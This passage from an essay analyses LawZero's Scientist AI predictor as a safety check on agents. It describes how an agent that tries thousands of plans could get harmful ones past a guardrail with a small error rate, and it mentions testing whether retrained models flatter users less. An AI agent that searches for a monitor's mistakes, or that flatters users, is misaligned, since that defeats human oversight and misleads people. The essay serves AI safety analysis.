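It also covers only one predictor at a time. Suppose ten services are about to publish the same forecast of a bank run. If one stayed silent, depositors would read the forecast elsewhere, so by its own check, each service adds almost no risk by publishing. All ten therefore publish, and the bank fails. A shared check could prevent this, but competitors would have to agree to one.

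Excluding agents is more serious, because checking an agent's actions is one of the main uses LawZero intends for the system. The argument for a small R_shell relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors, but an agent that searches for plans that pass the check may need only one. If the predictor rejects 99.9% of harmful plans, an agent that tries 10,000 different ones would get about ten through, even though the predictor has no aims and its errors are unrelated. TRT World quotes Bengio saying the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. That would reduce the error rate, but the agent can also make more attempts.

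LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, acknowledges these limits and says LawZero is now researching agents built on the predictor. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of errors inside the predictor, since accuracy and safety both depend on staying close to Pₙ, but it isn't true of the answers people receive. An accurate answer about a toxin can be dangerous, and the system becomes less useful when the check withholds it.

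### Outside views and possible tests

*AI Safety* (September 2026) supports the design as one layer of protection. The paper proposes supplementing the predictor's estimates with partly independent controls, so that the decision to let an agent install a software patch, for example, wouldn't depend on a single network. This seems the right response to an agent that searches for the predictor's mistakes, provided the other controls make different mistakes.

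*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design largely avoids this last problem because its predictor explicitly forecasts the effects of its own released answers.

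The 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't report results from a trained Scientist AI. At its launch, LawZero planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, in the hope of persuading donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor itself should not start from an existing language model, but that experiments that start from one could still be informative. Researchers could continue training such a model on the rewritten data and test whether it flatters users less and forecasts more accurately than the original. They couldn't use it to estimate R_shell for the actual design, though, because the model would start with everything it had learned from imitating people.
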